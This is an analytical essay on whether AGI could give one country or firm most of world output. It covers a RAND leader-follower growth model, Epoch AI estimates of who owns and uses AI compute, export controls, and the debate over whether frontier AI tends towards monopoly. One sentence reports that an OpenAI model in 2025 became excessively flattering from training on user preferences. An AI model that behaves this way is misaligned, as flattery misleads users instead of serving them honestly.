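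America's lead is therefore large in hardware and investment, small in the quality of models, and hard to see in how much people use AI. This fits Davidson's expectation that a country can dominate the production of AI while people everywhere use it. During an 11-month delay, the United States would grow from a quarter to half of world output only if its output doubled about every seven months. But the delay could be much longer for whole industries than for AI models, because a country needs electricity, data centres and skilled people to use a model.

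The Council of Economic Advisers collects forecasts of how much AI that can replace only some human work will raise GDP, and leaves AGI outside the scope of its analysis. The forecasts range from 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years. The Council does not estimate how far national shares of world output will move, but even if the United States got the whole 45% and no other country gained anything, its share would rise only from 25.5% to 33%.

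If AI could do everything humans do, growth could rise to 45% a year, according to a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that the paper cites. If only the United States grew that fast and the rest of the world grew 3% a year, the country would produce more than half of world output in a little over three years. The paper promotes the Trump administration's policies for "American AI dominance", but its figures come mostly from outside researchers.

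### A model of a leader and a follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND models two economic blocs after the arrival of AGI to see whether the forces that widen a lead are stronger than those that erode it. Sytsma uses the title phrase for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot restore the balance. The term describes the leader's resources, not whether the leader would use them to coerce anyone.

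The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their technology is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI they put to work, and the hardware gap is the difference in how much they have to run it on. The leader begins with a head start lasting between 3 and 24 months, during which outside advantages, such as better research institutions, push all three gaps up. Once those advantages have faded, the gaps change as follows:

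Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Yearly change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The gaps are natural logarithms of ratios. A technology gap of 0.69 means the leader's technology is twice as productive as the follower's, and a gap of 1.39 means it is four times as productive. If investment responds quickly to opportunities, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

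| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | how fast a technology gap shrinks by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | how fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | how fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
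| μ | how much extra income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The three λs account for diffusion. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else sustains a technology gap, the gap halves in five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it, as in an intelligence explosion. In these terms, Kokotajlo argues that AGI would make λx positive, while Davidson argues that trade and copying could keep it negative.

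Sytsma bases the range for λz on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. The range for λh reflects the 2.5 to 6.5 years it takes to build a chip factory and the 1.25 to 5.5 years it takes to build a data centre. The values of μ correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. No comparable evidence exists for β and ρ, so Sytsma lets them range from no effect to a very strong one.

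Hardware is scarce in the model when the leader's deployment gap is bigger than its hardware gap, meaning that the leader wants to use more AI than its machines can run. The hardware gap then replaces the deployment gap in the first equation and in the income gap, because developers can learn only from AI that is running, and only running AI can produce income. τ pulls the planned deployment back towards what the hardware can support.

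### How a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion

Suppose λx is negative, so the follower does gradually copy the leader's technology. The lead can still grow if using AI improves it and better AI gets used more. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

βρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of the forces that shrink the two gaps. The terms on each side are multiplied because each gap helps sustain the other. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β divided by the absolute value of λx, which can in turn sustain a deployment gap of βρ divided by λx × λz. If the result is more than 1, each trip round the loop produces a bigger gap than the last. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

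When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. A richer leader builds more data centres, runs more AI in them, learns from running it, and gets richer. The lead grows if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

The μ on the right appears because more hardware also raises income directly, so the hardware gap shrinks more slowly. The shortage limits the leader at first, but it also limits the follower, and the leader can afford to build what it lacks sooner.

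Sytsma gives two illustrative sets of parameters on which both conditions can be checked. In the "stable gap" set, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The "development flywheel" set has faster diffusion, with λs of −0.2, but much stronger feedback, with β and ρ at 0.9 and μ at 0.1.

| Parameter set | Hardware | Strength of the loop | Strength of diffusion | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
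| Stable gap | plentiful | 0.08 | 0.0225 | grows |
| Stable gap | scarce | 0.01 | 0.015 | shrinks |
| Development flywheel | plentiful | 0.81 | 0.04 | grows |
| Development flywheel | scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | grows |

The "stable gap" depends on hardware being scarce. With enough hardware, the same parameters would make the lead grow without limit. When hardware is scarce, the equations imply that the lead eventually halves about every 32 years, so it looks nearly permanent in a 20-year simulation. A policy that relieved a chip shortage could therefore turn a slowly closing gap into a widening one, if it let the leader deploy more AI than the follower.

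With the flywheel parameters, the technological lead grows whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. The logarithmic gaps double about once a year when hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years when it is scarce. Slow investment can also delay this growth. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot turn a growing lead into a shrinking one, because the technology and deployment equations don't depend on how fast other capital accumulates.

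### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with fast and slow investment for each, and lasted 20 simulated years. Sytsma counted how many ended with the leader's income per person at least 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster, compounded annually, to reach that ratio.

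| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast investment | Lead shrinks, slow investment | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but has almost no effect on how often the lead shrinks. Whether the lead shrinks depends on the feedback and diffusion parameters, which the head start does not change. In the remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the case, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

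Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx and took about ten years on average to get there. Another 80 reached it through the loop of income and hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. A flywheel that spins fast enough soon uses up the available hardware, and the slower loop takes over. Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond to a growing gap, and found that acting early generally mattered more than acting forcefully.

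### Why these shares are not probabilities

The simulation was equally likely to draw any value of λx between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws should have been positive. The choice of range therefore largely determined how often intelligence explosions occurred in the results, so the table's figures of 39% to 62% are not estimates of the probability that AGI will create a 100-fold gap.

Readers can reweight these results by how likely they think a positive λx is. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that λx is positive would put the overall chance of a 100-fold gap at about 42%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance would put it at about 13%. Both figures still depend on the ranges for all the other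 parameters.

Those ranges also favour divergence. The strongest diffusion they allow gives a λx × λz of 0.108. β and ρ each average 0.5, and their product exceeds 0.108 in about 65% of draws, so with plentiful hardware most draws would produce a growing lead even with diffusion that strong. There is no evidence on whether the real feedback between the use of AI and its quality is close to this strong or weaker.

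The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of the improvement matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. But a fixed speed-up of this kind adds the same amount to the technology gap every year. Using the number as λx makes the yearly addition grow with the gap, which is a much stronger assumption.

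At the other end of the range, a λx of −0.30 halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. That may be fast for a whole economy's technology, but gaps between countries' best AI models seem to close sooner. The parameters also stay constant throughout a run. Sytsma notes that followers might copy more as they fall further behind, since there is more to copy, and that the gap would then grow very large but not without limit.

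Davidson expects diffusion mainly because followers can trade for the leader's technology, but the model doesn't explicitly include trade. A German factory that rents American AI becomes more productive at once, without Germany having to develop anything. The model can represent this only indirectly, by making the gaps between leader and followers shrink faster. Trade could also favour the leader, if cheap access to its AI discouraged followers from building their own.

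Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Relaxing this assumption in an appendix, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. But when people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens every loop that depends on deployment. The simulations therefore describe a world in which AGI already exists and works reliably, and they don't estimate how likely that is.

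### From income gaps to shares of the world

The results compare one bloc's income with another's, and the same gap implies very different shares of world output for actors of different sizes. If we treat the rest of the world as the follower and assume that populations stay the same, an actor's share depends on its starting share and on the factor by which its output has grown relative to everyone else's.

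| Starting share | Share after a 1.3-fold relative gain | Share after a 100-fold relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (United States) | 30% | 97% |
| 17% (China) | 21% | 95% |
| 1% (larger than any firm) | 1.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% (a very large firm) | 0.13% | 9% |

The United States would need a threefold gain to reach half of world output, and China would need about a fivefold gain. If the real world behaved like the runs that reached a 100-fold gain, either country could control most of world output well before the 20 years were up. If it behaved like the slowly diverging runs, the US share would rise by about five percentage points and stay far below half.

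Treating everyone else as a single follower favors the leader in one respect, because it ignores the possibility that one of the others has its own runaway lead. If the leading bloc is the United States and its allies, the simulations test only whether the bloc stays ahead of its rivals, not whether any one member controls it.

The model does not include firms, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A firm that starts with 0.1% of world output and grows 100-fold relative to everyone else ends up with 9%. To reach half, it would need to grow about a thousandfold and also keep its technology from competitors in its own country.

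## Who owns the world's AI compute, and what ownership gives them

If AI did most of the world's work, the actor running the most AI would have the largest workforce. Its size would depend on compute, the computing capacity for developing and running AI, and on how much work the actor's models got out of it:

AI workforce = compute in operation × work per unit of compute

Researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips to this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The latest version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, counts as about 2.3 H100s on this measure.

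The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI puts the cost of an H100 at about $25,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the hardware needed to replace one human worker at $15,000. On those figures, the chips could replace about 27 million of the world's more than three billion workers. But compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that pace, there would be enough to replace the whole human workforce in about five years.

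A better model can make up for fewer chips. Suppose one company has 5 million H100-equivalents and its rival has 1 million. If the rival's model does five times as much work per chip, both companies can do the same amount of AI work. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slower rate, a fivefold improvement takes about nine months, although part of it comes from cheaper chips. So a company nine months behind could keep up by running five times as much compute, as long as its older model can do the job at all. If that model can't design a working engine, running five copies of it may not help.

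### Who owns the chips

Most AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. The table gives shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Its figures for the other hyperscalers come from a summary of Epoch's data on longform.social.

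| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5 million | 24% |

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from financial data. It uses each chip maker's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips the maker sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that hyperscalers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits between companies. Epoch checks the split against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from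 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median. In most of its 90% intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The interval for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The totals leave out smuggled chips and include worn-out ones, though Epoch thinks the worn-out chips matter little because most of the stock is new. Epoch also assigns ownership informally. Outside investors own part of some of these data centres, and others are collateral for loans.

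These errors could change the companies' ranking, but they are too small to give anyone a majority. If Google owned 50% more compute than Epoch estimates, it would still have little more than a third of the total.

### Who uses them

Owners rent out much of this compute, so the companies that build the best AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The developers' shares below assume that a total of 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

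| Developer | Compute used (90% interval), millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world total (90% interval) | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% (8–14%) | rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% (6–16%) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% (5–11%) | rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% (4–10%) | Meta |
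| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% (3–4%) | SpaceX |

Together, the five developers used about 38% of the world's compute, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If they take six, only about 12 million chips were running and the five used 51%. The remaining compute ran other companies' models, image generators, the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and much else.

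The evidence behind these estimates varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used this figure to estimate how many chips it had. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors how much power Anthropic had.

Google, the largest owner, had about 25% of the world's AI compute, while the largest user accounted for about 11%. Google DeepMind, Google's AI developer, used roughly 40% of the compute Google had running.

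### Owning, renting and making chips

A company that rents chips from their owner decides what they compute until the contract ends. The owner collects the rent and decides who gets the chips next. In 2026, SpaceX rented out its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre to its competitor Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year. An owner that wanted the largest possible AI workforce would have kept those chips, but SpaceX evidently valued renting them out more.

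Chipmakers have a different kind of control, because they can influence who gets the next chips. Chipmaking is also far more concentrated than chip ownership. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

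The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because ASML makes all of them. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100, because TSMC in Taiwan does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410. The shares in the table of owners score a little above 1,200 by the same method.

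Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, but it sells them. Suppose it kept all its new chips instead, and still produced 60% of new compute while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year. Starting from nothing, it would own 37% of the world's compute after one year and 51% after two. But it would lose the sales that pay for its chips and have to build data centres for them. It would still depend on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, any of which could stop supplying it.

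### Legal authority and export controls

Governments have authority over the chips on their territory, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China has 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Customs records work well for this because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to a Taiwanese report on the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

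The American figure is close to the Council of Economic Advisers' 74%. The Chinese figure is higher than the 5% in the table of owners, partly because that table leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median to the table would raise the Chinese companies' share to about 8%.

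The American government is therefore the only actor with authority over most of the world's AI compute. It can tell Nvidia not to sell to China, but it doesn't decide what Google's data centres work on.

Export controls limit how powerful a chip American companies may sell abroad. Nvidia responded to earlier limits by designing weaker chips for China. When the US government tightened the rules on one of these, the H20, official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a seller can get a licence only if it shows that its exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

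Export controls lower China's share of AI compute and, while chips are scarce, raise other countries' shares, because the chips China can't buy go to other buyers. China can't yet make enough chips to replace them. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

The export controls do not fully block China's access to compute. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent compute in other countries.

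China also has leverage over American chipmakers. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), they buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such cases is losing the material altogether, and that a higher price would hardly matter because the material makes up so little of a chip's cost. Even so, Epoch calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

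### How fast shares can change

Compute is growing so quickly that today's shares could soon be out of date. If the world's stock triples in a year, two thirds of the chips at the end of the year are new. An owner that began with 25% and bought nothing would fall to 8.3%. To reach 50%, it would have to take 62.5% of the new chips. In general, if the stock grows by a factor g and no chips retire:

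New share = old share / g + share of new chips × (1 − 1/g)

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but growth has since slowed. At the latest measured rate of 2.6-fold a year, an owner with 25% of the stock would need about 66% of the new compute to reach half within a year. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data point to a similar rate, with the compute added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

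| Yearly growth of world compute | Share of new compute a 25% owner needs to reach half in one year | The same, over two years | Share left after a year if an owner of half stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 100% | 70% | 33% |
| 2.6-fold | 66% | 54% | 19% |
| 3-fold | 62.5% | 53% | 17% |
| 4.6-fold | 57% | 51% | 11% |

The last row uses Li's estimate of how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents grew in the same year. That measure also includes memory and the connections between chips, which have improved faster than raw speed. If running agents is what matters, old chips lose their importance even sooner.

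Owning compute today gives little protection against a determined buyer. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a newcomer with no chips could own a majority after two years by buying 59% of new compute. An owner with a 60% share would lose its majority in about ten weeks if it stopped buying and others bought its usual share of new chips. Even a 90% share would fall below half in about seven months. An owner has to keep buying at least half of all new compute to be sure of keeping its majority, so chipmakers and their governments could end that majority by refusing to supply more.

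Slower growth would make a majority harder to win but easier to keep. If compute grew only 10% a year, an owner with 60% could stop buying chips for almost two years before losing its majority, although by then old chips would be wearing out faster than the formula allows for.

The five hyperscalers, which compete with one another, had to acquire about 72% of new AI compute for seven quarters to raise their combined share of the world's total from 63% to 71%.

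### What a majority would cost

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Buying 66% of new compute at average prices would therefore cost about $660 billion a year. Google's capital spending for all purposes was about $90 billion in 2025, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The American government could more easily afford $660 billion, which is 2% of the country's GDP.

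The real cost would be higher, because chipmakers can't expand quickly to meet a surge in demand. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025. A buyer that doubled its order would therefore have to outbid rivals for a nearly fixed supply, and those rivals would be willing to pay almost as much. The cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

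Google can avoid some of this competition by designing its own chips. Its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. But recent sales growth implies that the whole industry added the equivalent of about 9 million H100s that quarter, so TPUs made up just over a fifth. Google had also planned for Anthropic to buy some of these TPUs, and TPUs need the same scarce packaging and memory as other chips.

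An actor might come to use most of the world's AI compute before any actor owns most of it. Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple the amount they use every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. OpenAI alone, starting from 11%, would need more than five years to reach half at the same growth rates.

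Epoch doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute for long. Once they use most of the world's compute, their supply can grow only as fast as the industry produces more. For the quadrupling to continue, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

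### Would a majority of compute bring a majority of output?

The United States already has 72% of the world's AI compute but only about a quarter of world output. Compute is still a very small part of the economy. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, renting every AI chip running at the end of 2025 would have cost $280 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output. The figure is still below 1% after allowing for the growth in compute and the higher prices of 2026.

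Suppose the owners of compute receive a fraction c of world output. An actor that owns a share s of the compute, and nothing else, receives s × c. With 60% of the compute, it would receive half of world output only if c were at least 83%. With all of the compute, it would still need c to be at least 50%.

If AI replaced every worker and labour's half of world output went to the owners of compute, their share of output, c, would be 50%. An owner of 60% of the compute would receive 30% of world output. The United States, with 72% of the compute and a quarter of all other output, would receive 49%. A c of 50% is a generous assumption, because much human work is physical and would also require robots, and competition between owners would push rents down. But c could exceed 50% if AI made the rest of the economy cheap relative to compute.

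Owners that rent out their chips receive only the rent, while their customers keep the profits from using the chips. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. An owner could try to earn more by not renewing its rental contracts and using the chips itself, but it would then need enough profitable work for them, much of it in other people's factories.

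A compute owner could still do great damage to a competitor by refusing to rent to it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and supply is so tight that they couldn't quickly replace a large provider. Google, for example, both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Both developers have been adding providers, which makes them less vulnerable to losing any single one. OpenAI has signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic with CoreWeave and SpaceX. If one owner had most of the world's compute, they could be left without an alternative.

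## Whether one developer could monopolise frontier AI

A developer with few chips of its own could still dominate AI if nobody else had a model as good, because owners of compute would depend on it for the most valuable work. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put the market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023 and cite forecasts that the technology could underpin 7% to 10% of world GDP within a decade. A monopolist that captured that entire share would still control far less than half of world output. But Korinek and Vipra add that if these models reached AGI, the market for them would be the entire economy.

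### What makes a monopoly natural

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more firms could:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Here C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and Q1 and Q2 are the amounts that two firms would produce. The usual cause is a large one-time cost followed by a small cost for each unit. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If another firm built one, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building. So other firms have little reason to build a second factory.

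AI models have a similar cost structure. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By September 2024 it charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from the updated GPT-4o, so an answer of a few hundred words cost less than a cent.

Goldstein and Salib use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model such as GPT-5 and $5 billion to run it for the public. The table shows what it would cost to serve the whole market if every developer trained its own model and running costs were proportional to use. The second row uses a training cost ten times as high.

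| Fixed cost per developer | Total cost with one developer | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |

One developer is cheapest in both rows, so both meet the definition on these assumptions. Goldstein and Salib's figures support a weaker claim than the one in their title, which is that duplication costs little compared with the size of the market. In the first row, a second developer adds 17% to total costs, and plenty of customers would pay that much extra for a model they preferred. In the second row, a second developer adds 67%.

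The true fixed cost is probably higher than the figure in the first row. Korinek and Vipra point out that published training costs usually include only the final run, not the trial runs before it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose a lot of money, probably because they spend on research and growth. But research spending isn't optional if a developer has to keep it up to stay at the frontier.

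### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra expect the fixed cost to keep rising. Developers have increased the compute they use to train frontier models about fourfold a year for 15 years, and their spending on it about threefold a year. If these trends continue, a model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. As the cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But better models should also earn more, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

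They compare the industry to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which competed fiercely and lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Some AI developers had already dropped out by 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai.

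User data could add to a leader's advantage. A popular product collects more data, which its developer can use to improve the product and attract more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made this argument in 2022, along with the argument from fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra think the effect exists but is not the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a follower can benefit more than the leader if extra data soon stops helping much. Korinek and Vipra worry more about habit, since people tend to stay with the product they already use.

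Companies can also use their strength in one market to gain an advantage in another. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration within and across layers. Besides its chips and data centres, Google has YouTube's data to train models on and office software to put them into. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could stifle OpenAI while building competing models. OpenAI has since added other providers, so that dependence has weakened.

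In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described an industry in which GPT-4 had a significant lead and OpenAI had most of the market. By September 2024, 14 companies had produced better models than the original GPT-4. In an updated version of their paper that November, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers and described competition as fierce. Users comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models would be expected to prefer OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

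Prices had fallen so far that they barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists expect this when firms sell nearly identical products and keep undercutting each other. We can infer little about the long run from this, however, because the platforms of the early 2000s also competed fiercely before one firm came to dominate each market.

### Why followers might keep catching up

Goldstein and Salib reply that training the best model in the world is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. The leader can then charge monopoly prices only for tasks that the followers' models can't do. Once a free model can do a task, the leader has to match its price or lose the customer.

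They give two reasons to expect this to continue. The first is that training gets cheaper. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They compare this to a railway whose construction cost falls at the same rate. A few years after the first company lays its track, a competitor can lay another for far less and compete on price.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. They say V3 came a year after GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost. By their own figures the cost was closer to a twentieth, and the releases were about 21 months apart. If training costs had followed the trend of halving every eight months, GPT-4's $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million in that time, considerably more than DeepSeek spent. Critics object that the $5 million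 excludes the research that made training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

But at that rate of halving, a follower that waits six months saves only about 40%. To match a leader for a small fraction of the cost, it also has to use cheaper chips, engineer unusually well or learn from the leader. Fast following therefore depends partly on how much the leader reveals.

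The other reason is that capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes a large multiple of the compute behind the last one. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If performance were proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, for example, a leader would need about 1,000 times a follower's compute to perform twice as well, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of its performance.

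A small difference in performance can still matter a great deal. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. Customers with long tasks might pay much more for the second model.

Goldstein and Salib argue that developers don't need data from millions of customers for what is now the most important training method, reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them to predict ever more human-written text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems many times and the training process strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. This takes engineers who can devise good problems, build virtual environments for the model to work in, and check the results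 automatically. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as happened in 2025 when one of OpenAI's models became excessively flattering.

Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might become important again for work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician might have to watch a real job by video and direct the person doing it. Reinforcement learning removes one advantage of size, but it also adds to fixed costs because good training environments are expensive to build.

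Their last argument is that models differ in ways customers care about. One may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and some people find one less irritating. Customers may therefore pay for several, even if one is better on average. An early lead hasn't guaranteed dominance either. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had enormous computing resources, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

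### How close the followers were in 2026

The most direct test of fast following is the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed by about four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is less than the six that Goldstein and Salib assume. But the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, and companies could stop releasing open-weight models. Korinek and Vipra expect that safety concerns might eventually rule out open release of the most capable models.

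Far fewer developers are at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, which is now SpaceXAI. Several have held the lead at different times, which would be unlikely if an early lead were decisive. A monopolist would have to pull away from both this small group and the larger group a few months behind it.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025. But the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of at least nine each year, so even a monopolist might have cut prices that much. The thin profit margins that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024 are better evidence, because a monopolist would have kept more of the savings.

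Competition on price may have weakened since then. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, although they caution that the two are hard to compare directly. When every developer's chips are busy, no developer has much reason to undercut the others. But the same shortage of capacity prevents any single developer from serving the whole market, however good its model is. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the first factory is running at full capacity and customers still want more ping-pong balls, so a second factory can pay for itself.

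### A software intelligence explosion in one company

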